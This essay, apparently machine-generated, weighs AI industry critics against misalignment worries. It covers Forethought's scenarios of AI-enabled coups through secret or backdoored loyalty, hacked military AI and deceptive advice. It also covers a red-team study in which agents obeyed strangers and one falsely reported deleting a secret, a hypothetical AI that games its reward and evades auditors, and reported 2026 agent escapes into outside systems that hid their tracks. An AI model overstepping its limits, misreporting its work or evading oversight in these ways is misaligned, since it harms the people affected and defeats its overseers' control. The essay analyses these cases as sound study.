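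Brennan and colleagues at AI Now had answered a similar objection in 2025, after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to one of OpenAI's but trained with far less computing power. They replied that the most advanced models would still be expensive to build, and this has held up. Amodei predicted in 2024 that training a leading model would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. A bank that wants a good summary of a contract can use a cheap model, but one that wants the best defense against hackers may have to buy from one of a few companies.

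They also expected demand to grow enough to cancel out the savings, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If the price falls 13-fold, customers spend more on AI only if they use more than 13 times as much of it. That seems to be happening. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026.

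Their broadest reply was that cloud companies win whether computing power stays scarce, because they control the supply, or models become more efficient, because their own costs fall and they can sell more. Since this reply predicts the same winners from opposite events, neither event can count as evidence for it. A better test would be whether the companies that download models run them on their own machines or on rented ones. DoorDash, for example, was already using Amazon's cloud service to access AI models. If it now runs a Chinese model there, it has changed its model supplier but still pays Amazon.

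Nvidia's share price fell by almost 17% on the day investors reacted to DeepSeek's release, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought that cheap models would hurt the company that sold the chips but help companies with many customers. This supports AI Now's argument about distribution, though it also shows that the largest tech companies don't all gain from the same events.

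The congressional response fits AI Now's argument about geopolitics better than its argument about markets. The committee chairs called Chinese models a security risk and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The risk may be real, but the restrictions would also shield American AI companies from some of their cheapest competitors. The chairs also proposed building up American open models, which would restore some of that competition.

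### When a startup becomes a giant

AI Now's description of startups as barnacles has become much less accurate for the two largest. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. When it went public on November 19, 2026, its closing share price valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is 28 times as much, and roughly what Meta was worth at the end of 2025. The claim that there was little demand for AI was also wrong, though high revenue doesn't guarantee high profits.

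The description fits smaller startups better. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google licensed the technology of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively, and hired their leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI did become giants, but they used Big Tech's money and servers. Amazon and Google bought shares in Anthropic early, so they have gained from its rise.

The critics can also reply that power is still concentrated even if two more companies share it. A business that could once buy advanced AI from Google can now also buy it from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can bargain for better terms. But a data labeler in Nairobi or an applicant rejected by hiring software gains very little from the added competition. The new companies are good evidence that outsiders with enough money can still enter the market, but not that power has spread much further.

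### Who decides at Anthropic

A company's market share is different from control over the company, and Anthropic's stock offering is an unusually clear example. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The shares made up only about 5% of the company and gave buyers almost no say in running it.

Fortune describes the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026):

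- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.
- The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.
- The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so would not cost them this vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

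If all the shareholders except the founders wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, or to make them stricter, they would together have 49.9% of the vote and the founders could outvote them. Shareholders can sell their stock, but the buyers would have the same weak votes.

Anthropic's defenders see the founders' and trustees' control as protection against investors who might put profit before safety. Critics can reasonably answer that seven founders and a few trustees, none of whom the public elected, will make decisions that affect millions of people. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the arrangement is good depends on how the founders and trustees use their power. Outsiders have few ways to correct them if they use it badly.

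Competition law wouldn't change who controls Anthropic. Even if a regulator helped rivals take half of its customers, the founders would still control the company. Ordinary voting shares would give investors more control, but they wouldn't make Anthropic smaller or give its users or workers a vote. The FTC noted that Amazon and Google had only non-voting shares in Anthropic, so their influence came from money and computing power.

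AI Now's reports are mainly about market dominance. Control of a single company matters more to people who fear that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group carry out a coup.

### What AI Now wants to change

In its roadmap, the AI Now Institute proposes separating the layers of the AI industry. Cloud companies could not develop large AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to spin off their cloud businesses. Model developers would have to stay out of related markets, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Regulators would review or restrict partnerships like Amazon's with Anthropic.

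Other proposals would bar cloud companies from favoring their own products, punishing customers for building rival ones or using customers' data to compete with them. A company that trained a model on illegally obtained data would have to delete both the data and the model, a penalty the FTC has already used in several cases. AI Now also wants states to stop or slow the construction of data centers until they have rules to protect the environment and people's electricity bills.

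AI Now thinks AI often doesn't work well, but its remedies could still be useful if that view proves wrong. The table shows how they might fare if the technology turned out very differently from what the critics expect.

| Remedy | If AI proves far less capable | If AI proves far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud companies out of the market for models | Matters little, because few people would buy the models | Matters more, because a company that owned both could deny rivals the computing power they need |
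| Restrict cloud companies' investments in AI startups | Matters little, because investors would leave anyway | Still useful, but startups would need billions from somewhere else |
| Stop cloud companies from punishing or copying their customers | Still useful, because businesses used the cloud before modern AI | Still useful |
| Delete models trained on illegally obtained data | Still useful as a penalty for taking the data | Harder to impose, because hospitals or armies might depend on the model |
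| Limit data centers and their subsidies | Matters more, because households could end up paying for power plants that nobody needs | Still protects households, but delays something more valuable |

The rules on cloud companies' conduct and on electricity costs are the safest choices because they make sense in either case. Brennan and colleagues report that data centers' minimum contracts with utilities last only two years on average, while the utilities are investing billions in equipment for them. If demand for AI collapsed, other customers would pay for that equipment. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

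Splitting up the companies is riskier. It would probably make the industry more competitive, which is good for customers if AI is an ordinary product. But if AI is dangerous, more competition could lead companies to rush their safety tests, and a government that wanted to slow them down would have more companies to supervise. AI Now doesn't address this problem in its competition proposals, which are about companies with too much power rather than machines that people can't stop.

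The roadmap includes one rule for systems that might fail dangerously. AI Now would ban large general-purpose models from military systems, nuclear facilities and power grid management until the models pass the safety tests that engineers use for other critical equipment. That rule makes sense only if operators can't yet rely on AI to do what they want.

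## 2025: safety researchers turn to human power grabs, and the two arguments compared

Two essays about AI-assisted coups appeared nine weeks apart in early 2025. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, published in February, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) accused officials in Washington of using AI as an excuse to get rid of civil servants. In April, Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, about leaders who replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey them. The technology in the two essays is very different. Salvaggio was writing about chatbots that he thought couldn't do the civil servants' work, and Forethought about AI that would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

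### Forethought's routes to a coup

Anyone who wants to seize a government normally has to persuade soldiers to help. Forethought notes that even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Advanced AI could remove this protection through what Forethought calls singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

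Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. Suppose war seems likely and an army is rushing to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The president insists that the robots follow presidential orders, and the developers train them to obey both the president and the law without settling which comes first. The robots will then obey some of the president's illegal orders.

With secret loyalty, AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Eventually, some of these models could be running military equipment. Exclusive access means a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and Forethought thinks a lead of months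 could become enormous once AI speeds up its own development.

These conditions could lead to a coup in several ways, which require different things of the AI:

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Whom it must obey |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders the army's robots to take over | Replace human soldiers | The leader, even when the orders are illegal |
| Robots that passed inspection turn out to serve someone else | Replace soldiers and hide a loyalty from auditors | The hidden controller, through several generations of AI |
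| A small group hacks the army's robots | Hack far better than the army's defenders | The group that does the hacking |
| A company or official secretly builds a private army | Design weapons and run factories without people | Whoever is building the army |
| An elected leader uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and finally dissolve the legislature | Plan political strategy and do the work of many officials | The leader, against the interests of the public |
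| Officers hack the AI that advises the army, so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded | Give advice that most officers trust | The officers behind the coup |

A leader would not have to automate the whole army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough for a coup if they could keep other units from intervening.

Three of these routes (secret loyalty, the hacked robots and the false advice) depend on military AI acting against the army that operates it. An army whose AI reliably obeyed its lawful commanders would be safe from all three. Forethought therefore assumes that someone can get the AI to follow their orders, partly because of poor security, rather than that the AI will obey its official operators.

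Forethought also says that the risk exists whether or not people solve alignment. If they do, they could align AI with one person rather than the public. If they fail without noticing, a leader could attempt a coup with AI that only seems loyal. The coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Only obviously disobedient AI would deter a would-be dictator.

All of this rests on scenarios rather than evidence that anyone is planning a power grab. Forethought wrote that the necessary AI was far beyond what existed in April 2025. Researchers had already trained models to hide their goals until the models could act on them, but only crudely. Ways to detect hidden goals may improve as fast as ways to hide them. Forethought believes precautions could make the risk very small, for example if armies bought AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage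 a coup.

In a related argument, Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* says the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is the power it would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. People who find a rogue machine implausible often dismiss existential risk altogether, which Nielsen thinks is a mistake. His warning applies to critics who treat a machine takeover as the only way AI could cause a catastrophe.

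### Pope and Belrose on why control is easy

Forethought's argument works whether alignment is easy or hard. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, argue in *AI is easy to control* that alignment is easy.

Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can only reward or punish a child from the outside, but developers can inspect and change every number in a model. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, they argue, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuitry behind it could do something more useful. They expect even superhuman AI to remain controllable, since each generation could help people control the next.

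Belrose says their 1% estimate of extinction risk leaves out deliberate misuse by people. Pope also draws a political conclusion from the confident form of the easy-alignment argument. Because AI is so much easier to control than employees, Pope argues, governments and rich companies will be able to buy as much loyal labor as they can afford, and a society that becomes centralized enough may never recover.

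People in AI safety took Pope seriously. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, awarded him a $50,000 first prize, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay argued against the fear that an AI's aims could suddenly diverge from people's as it became more capable.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that years of thinking don't erase it. An AI that learned more like people do might also keep such a desire. Belrose replied that the argument that AI is easy to control doesn't depend on AI resembling today's language models, as long as developers can adjust its internals directly.

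Another reader, commenting on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, found a gap in the claim about successive generations. The process could continue indefinitely if each generation made sure that the next was really aligned. But if people can prevent disasters only by monitoring an AI closely while it works for them, their method might fail with the first generation whose work is too hard for anyone to check.

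Byrnes also thinks that an easy method would not be enough, because some people wouldn't use it. An army might want an AI determined to win at any cost. Other people might think it wrong to create minds only to serve, or might want to see what happened. If Byrnes is right, the confident form needs the extra premise that nearly everyone who can build powerful AI will choose to make it obedient.

### Salvaggio's coup

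Salvaggio wrote three weeks after President Trump returned to office. Trump had put Elon Musk in charge of cutting the government through a new body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk's allies were planning a custom chatbot for one federal agency and a central store of government data.

In Salvaggio's account, officials first say that AI can do a certain job. People then argue about how AI would do it instead of whether the job should go. The agency dismisses its staff and loses what they knew. Whoever runs the chatbot can then steer the agency through the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. When the system fails, only its builders can repair it, which gives them even more power. For this to happen, the AI "merely has to be considered a plausible competitor to human decision-making" until the staff have gone.

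Brennan and colleagues made a similar charge in June 2025, writing that tech "oligarchs" were using AI to justify breaking up the federal government and raiding citizens' data.

Forethought and Salvaggio give different reasons why civil servants matter. Forethought points out that they can refuse an order or tell the public about it, and that a leader could remove this check by replacing them with obedient AI. Salvaggio writes that they embody an agency's values and mission, so once they are gone, leaders can turn the agency to a different purpose, even if the software that replaces them performs badly.

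His example also leaves unclear how much AI contributes. By his own account, DOGE had effectively disbanded USAID, the foreign aid agency, and no chatbot took over its work. A government that wants to dismiss people can cite waste or the budget instead of AI. AI may make the excuse more convincing, but it is hard to know whether officials would have kept the staff without it.

The claim that builders profit from failure is only partly right, because a failure can bring work to the contracting industry while hurting the company responsible. When HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, broke down in 2013, the government replaced the main contractor with another.

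Salvaggio's argument does assume at one step that the chatbot will more or less follow its system prompt, because otherwise the prompt wouldn't give officials control. He thinks the software is incompetent, but he doesn't think it will disobey the people who write its instructions.

### One agency, three kinds of AI

In a hypothetical benefits agency, 1,000 caseworkers decide a million claims a year. A minister replaces 950 of them with AI from a private contractor. What happens next depends on whether the AI is weak or capable and, if it is capable, whether it is obedient.

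If the AI is weak, it might get one claim in ten wrong, or 100,000 a year. The remaining caseworkers can review 50,000 claims, so they couldn't correct more than half of the mistakes even if they knew which claims were wrong. The contractor charges extra for repairs. The minister has saved money and got rid of 950 people who might have objected, but can't use software this unreliable for anything subtle.

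A capable and obedient AI decides most claims correctly and quickly, which is good for claimants. Then, before an election, the minister orders it to delay payments in districts that support the opposition and to put a believable reason in every file. Human caseworkers might have exposed the order. If each of them had a 1% chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 kept quiet would be about 1 in 23,000. If only the remaining 50 knew, it would be 61%. If the order went only to the AI, no caseworker would know about it.

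Suppose the AI is capable but disobedient. The contractor rewarded it for clearing the backlog, and it learned to mark difficult claims as withdrawn. Its reports look excellent, so the minister feels in control while thousands of people go unpaid. When auditors discover the problem and add new checks, the AI passes them and continues in a less obvious way. The minister can still switch it off, but the agency has hardly anyone left to do the work. This is a serious failure of alignment, but it would become misalignment risk only if people couldn't stop the system.

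The same three possibilities affect the arguments about surveillance, labor and markets, as well as the two about coups:

| Argument | AI is weak | AI is capable and obeys | AI is capable and does not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Companies still collect data, and officials still act on bad scores. Reliable tracking drops out. | Every step survives, and software can read everyone's messages. | Companies still collect data, but a state can't be sure that what it learns is true. |
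| Labor | Badly paid data work, secret pay formulas and threats to replace people survive. Permanent mass replacement doesn't. | Every step survives, including mass replacement. | People can still lose their jobs, but employers may not get the work they wanted. |
| Markets | Owners of data centers keep their advantage for as long as customers keep paying. | Every step survives, though cheap models may limit what companies can charge. | Sellers still profit until failures frighten customers or governments. |
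| Forethought's coup | None of the routes works. | The routes survive if defenders lack equally good AI or strict controls. | A coup might succeed with AI that seems loyal, but the leader may then lose power to it. |
| Salvaggio's coup | Every step survives. | The agency still loses its staff and their knowledge, but dependence no longer comes from failure. | The agency still loses its staff and their knowledge, but those in charge can't rely on the system prompt. |

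If AI is weak, Forethought's argument fails, Salvaggio's is at its strongest, and the arguments about surveillance, labor and markets lose only their most ambitious claims. If AI disobeys its owners, that matters more to them than to the people it is used on. The claimant still goes unpaid, but the minister may no longer be the one who benefits.

### Four views of misalignment

The critics have different reasons for setting misalignment aside, and most of these reasons don't entail that alignment is easy.

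Some critics think the idea of misalignment risk is a category mistake. Salvaggio mocks the fear that "combining words into compelling arrangements" will lead to annihilation. Bender and Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude text, which implies that chatbots have no aims of their own. These critics reject the premise that there is an alignment problem, rather than claiming that the problem is easy to solve.

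Other critics accept that a system could go rogue but consider it improbable. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan took roughly this view in 2023. A critic who holds it because they trust developers to give very capable AI the right aims is implying that alignment is easy, but one who expects AI to remain too weak to take over is making no claim about alignment.

Gebru treats a misbehaving system as an ordinary engineering failure, like a collapsed bridge, that its maker should answer for. Such failures could still be common or hard to prevent. To reject misalignment risk, a critic would also have to argue that normal engineering will fix them in time.

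Finally, some people consider misalignment real but secondary. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. A person can hold these priorities and still think alignment is very hard. The paper also cites evidence that AI progress had slowed, which made the extreme risks less urgent in July 2025 than they are now.

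### *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to relying on human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to get this control from outside the model, through measures such as limiting its access to data and tools, monitoring it, and making it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Training models to refuse harmful requests has proved "extremely brittle", they write, and they doubt that anyone can fix this. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the email is for marketing or for a scam. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from gaining power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence, in their view, assume that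 very capable AI will gain power and so try to give it good aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. They think research could settle the question, much as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth because they didn't yet know whether it was on course to hit. But that 2% was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid, and a risk can be speculative in this sense without being small.

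They also expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would redesign it long before it could run a factory. An AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

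Salvaggio's essay challenges this reasoning. He describes officials who install AI without much caring whether it works, because they want the staff gone. If he is right, institutions may be least careful where the most power is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, but most of Forethought's routes to a coup involve the army. In the Minab strike, some military staff expected Maven to catch errors that its supplier said it was not meant to find.

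Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic risks. This ranking assumes that institutions can control AI, though not that developers can easily align it. If control failed, surveillance would still be harmful, but it might no longer be the bigger danger. They also oppose attempts to limit powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because doing so would concentrate power. They admit that if they are wrong, spreading AI widely could release an uncontrollable system.

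They defended this approach again in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replying to a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but thought its dangers justified restricting what companies could release. Slow economic change doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe, since a single system could do great damage before most businesses had adopted it.

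### AlgorithmWatch on long-term risk

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but focus on imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people AI affects.

Loi and colleagues mainly object to multiplying the chance of extinction by trillions of future people, because even a 1% chance then outweighs any present injustice. Yet the 1% may come from asking experts to guess about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues also complain that the calculation ignores rights, which other people's benefits are not supposed to cancel out.

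The problem remains even if we leave out future people. Pope and Belrose, who think AI is easy to control, estimate the risk at 1%, and 1% of the 8 billion people alive today is 80 million. Loi and colleagues can reasonably distrust such figures, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

Their case against the companies considers both obedient AI and AI that kills everyone, so it doesn't depend on AI being obedient. They argue that companies can safely talk about superintelligence because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. This overlooks the possibility of a smaller disaster that bankrupts a company and leaves many survivors who could sue it.

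Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until governments were unable to cooperate against an existential threat. If so, spreading power more evenly would also help protect people from misaligned AI. They say this idea needs more research. They are less cautious in claiming that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists keep their methods. 80,000 Hours comes from the longtermist tradition and still gives power concentration a high priority.

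### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

The view that companies are responsible for their AI systems gets harder to apply when an agent takes orders from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, access to a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had a human owner. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

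Someone other than its owner asked one agent, Ash, to delete a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email account and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but revealed it when asked for the whole email thread. Some agents ran commands for anyone who asked, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful.

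Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and they make no claims about the agents' inner lives. Gebru would probably approve of both choices. But Shapira and colleagues still couldn't say who was responsible for what the agent Ash did. It might be the person who made the request, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the programmers who gave the agent so much freedom, or the company that trained the model. A court could divide the blame among them, but it would first need to know how the agent came to act as it did.

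The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows what can go wrong rather than how often it does. The agents resisted some attacks, and better security could prevent others. But Shapira and colleagues consider it a fundamental weakness that a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream, so it can't reliably tell them apart.

The agents' problem was that they obeyed too many people, and nothing in the study suggests that they had a hidden aim. An owner can therefore lose control of AI that is trying to be helpful. This possibility is easy to miss in a debate between people who see AI as an obedient tool and people who see it as a rival.

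### What AI experts believe

Field used roughly those two categories in the 2025 survey of 111 experts, but the clusters were loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is perfect, so many people had a mixture of views.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation and control | 51% |
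| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% |
| People can always switch off AI that behaves badly | 35% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them must have agreed that AI will be a tool and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs are compatible, because people can cause a catastrophe with a tool. Also, 42% thought very advanced AI was too far away to worry about, so some experts probably dismissed the danger for that reason rather than because they thought AI could be switched off.

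The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, but people who are already worried probably also read more about them, and the survey results can't separate these two effects. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to.

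### Does "AI serves its owners" assume alignment?

Critics who say that AI serves its owners have to explain how it comes to serve them. Software helps a company only if it does roughly what the company wants, and this matters more as AI takes over more of the work. A critic who dismisses misalignment but expects owners to rule through very capable AI is therefore assuming that someone will solve alignment. Calling AI a tool makes the same assumption, because a tool is by definition something that people can use for their own purposes.

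The critics can reply that partial obedience is enough. A social media company doesn't choose every post that its software promotes, and some of those posts embarrass it, but the software still helps the company sell advertising. The company cares about who bears the consequences of the failures.

The weak AI at the benefits agency makes 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions. If the contractor earns $2 for each decision and spends 50 cents on it, its profit is $1.5 million. If each mistake costs a claimant $300, the claimants lose $30 million. The contractor profits from unreliable AI as long as nobody makes it pay for those losses. A court that made it cover 5% of them would wipe out the profit. The critics' demand for liability therefore makes sense even if they are wrong about what AI will become.

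An AI that only appears obedient can also help a leader hold power for a while. A leader who believes an AI is loyal can dismiss the people who might have refused an order, and they lose their power immediately, even if the AI later turns out to be disloyal.

This reply works well for the critics' claims about companies and governments today, but less well for predictions that a few owners will stay in power permanently. Partial obedience is enough only while the failures mostly hurt other people and the owners can still correct the system. An AI that could prevent its owners from correcting it would no longer serve them. Anyone who predicts a lasting oligarchy run through very capable AI therefore has to assume lasting obedience, which is close to assuming that people will solve alignment.

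The reply also gives the critics a reason to take misalignment more seriously. If owners can profit from AI that only seems obedient, they have less reason to check whether it is. The minister with the disobedient AI has excellent reports and a shrinking backlog, and would have to pay for an investigation that could only make those results look worse.

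## 2026: escaped agents, calls for a slowdown and a split among the critics

Whether AI obeys the people who run it became a practical question in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left their closed test environment, against explicit instructions, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside systems, and that OpenAI's agents got into the portal of Australia's public health insurance program.

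Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Days later, Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to pace AI development. By September 14, Altman and Musk had also called for a slowdown.

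On September 23, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international standards. Six days later, executives including Amodei, Musk and Brockman joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of safety standards. Goodman (2026) describes these standards as voluntary in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

### How the critics replied

Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, replied while the executives were still making their appeals. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She wrote that the talk was convenient whatever the executives believed, so her case, unlike that of many critics in 2023, didn't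 depend on their being insincere.

Gebru told Democracy Now! in October that technology leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". She also repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Two days earlier, after three weeks of warnings about extinction, the executives had signed voluntary standards. These fit her description well, since the companies accepted no new legal duty.

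In November she told Duran that the warnings carry a hidden message, that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Defining the worst danger as the death of everyone gives lower priority to most of the disasters people already face.

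Gebru's account of the executives' motives is harder to test. She said they had stepped up the rhetoric because of coming stock offerings and defense contracts, and also that they were now using it as an excuse not to go public. Anthropic went public two weeks later. She may have had different companies in mind, but if the same motive explains both going public and staying private, a company's decision isn't evidence for or against that motive.

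In October, Whittaker also rejected the apocalyptic predictions and warned about people using AI negligently, according to El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Press* summarizes related comments by two researchers at the institute, which Whittaker co-founded. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, told WIRED that people should separate real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and that risk assessment already has rigorous methods. Boyan Milanov told The New York Times that AI companies are responsible when they fail to follow standard cybersecurity practice.

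Khlaaf's complaint applies to Hubinger's estimate, a personal judgment he posted on social media. It applies much less to the escapes, which were incidents at known companies. Investigators can study them as they would a plane crash.

### Did the warnings take over the lawmakers' agenda?

The New York City Council provides a small test of the distraction claim. Speaker Julie Menin called a rare hearing of the whole council for October 5, after Coxon and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raised the alarm. The New York City branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) organized a rally in response. In its notice, *AI City Council Hearing* (2026), the branch complained that the new bills on the agenda were vague and that the council could already pass other bills against "real harms, right now".

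The extinction warnings influenced how the council spent that day, but they also gave the critics an audience. DSA Tech Action's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) urged residents to testify about face recognition, electricity bills and surveillance pricing (setting prices using data about the individual customer). Without the warnings, there might have been no hearing at which to raise these subjects. Whether the council passes the older bills is a better test of the warnings' effect than how it spent that day.

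A related claim is that extinction talk lets technology executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for it in 2025, but the events of 2026 support it better. In their July letter, AI company employees had asked Washington to help slow down the most advanced AI. On September 1, a week before Coxon resigned, Tim Scott discussed the letter in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) and warned that such a plan could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. That same month, executives spoke at the Security Council and signed standards at the White House, and the New York council invited others to testify.

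By the DSA's account, however, only Meta agreed to send someone to the New York hearing without the threat of a subpoena. Executives who wanted to use the fear of extinction to shape the law would presumably have been glad to attend. The companies may have preferred places where nobody could question them under oath, which would fit the critics' suspicions, but a city council is also less important than the Security Council.

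### Negligence and disobedience

Milanov and Gebru treat the escapes as security failures. A company that tests how well its agents can hack should cut the test computers off from the internet, monitor the agents and be able to stop them quickly. If it doesn't, and the agents damage someone else's systems, the company should pay for the damage. A court could decide such a case without settling what the agents were trying to do or whether they can try to do anything.

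The critics think companies' responsibility for their tools is at stake. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) argues that companies "launder responsibility" for what they built when they describe their tools as so intelligent that the tools might choose to destroy humanity. The essay begins with a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The mathematicians were complaining about companies that rush out solutions to famous problems to show off their models, although the declaration's title refers to a "misalignment of AI in mathematics".

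Ringer says companies are making "deliberate decisions to disempower other humans". That fairly describes a choice to use mathematics as advertising, but not the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI ordered the break-in, and doing so would have been worse than negligence.

Negligence generally means failing to take reasonable care against harm that one should have foreseen. So a critic who calls the escapes negligent is also saying that OpenAI should have expected its agents to get out if they could. People don't expect most software to break into another company, even when it runs on a computer with an internet connection. The charge of negligence is convincing because the agents could find a way out and OpenAI had reason to think they might.

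The charge also leaves open why the agents acted against their instructions. There are at least three possible explanations, and each has a different remedy:

| Possible explanation | Remedy | What might happen with more capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agents misread the instruction or lost track of it | Clearer instructions, and better ways to separate them from other text | They might make this mistake less often |
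| Training had rewarded finishing the task much more than respecting limits | Different training | They might get better at evading the limits |
| The agents had come to pursue something beyond the task | Finding out what it is, which researchers can't yet do reliably | They might hide it until they could act on it |

The limited public evidence favors the second explanation. Ringer writes that the tools found a way out because some of the tests were too hard. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the agents tried to cover their tracks. This counts against a simple misunderstanding, because an agent that thought it had permission would have had nothing to hide. It isn't conclusive, since hackers routinely remove traces of their work and the agents could have copied the habit from their training data. No public evidence suggests that the agents had an aim beyond the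 tests.

Gebru's explanation, that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, is also the second one. But OpenAI had also told them not to go online, so training that made them do it was a failure of alignment, as with the boat-racing program that circled for points. The escapes do not amount to misalignment risk, because the companies regained control.

The cause matters because isolation can protect only a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 tests and the agent tries to get out in one of every 1,000. If isolation stops 99% of those 10 attempts, the company can expect about one escape in every 100,000 tests. Customers who buy the agent want it to send emails, buy things and change files on the internet, so they can limit its access but can't isolate it completely. In 10,000 jobs, the same tendency could produce 10 attempts to do something forbidden, with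 much weaker barriers to stop them. Better isolation would make the tests safer, but reducing the number of attempts would require better training.

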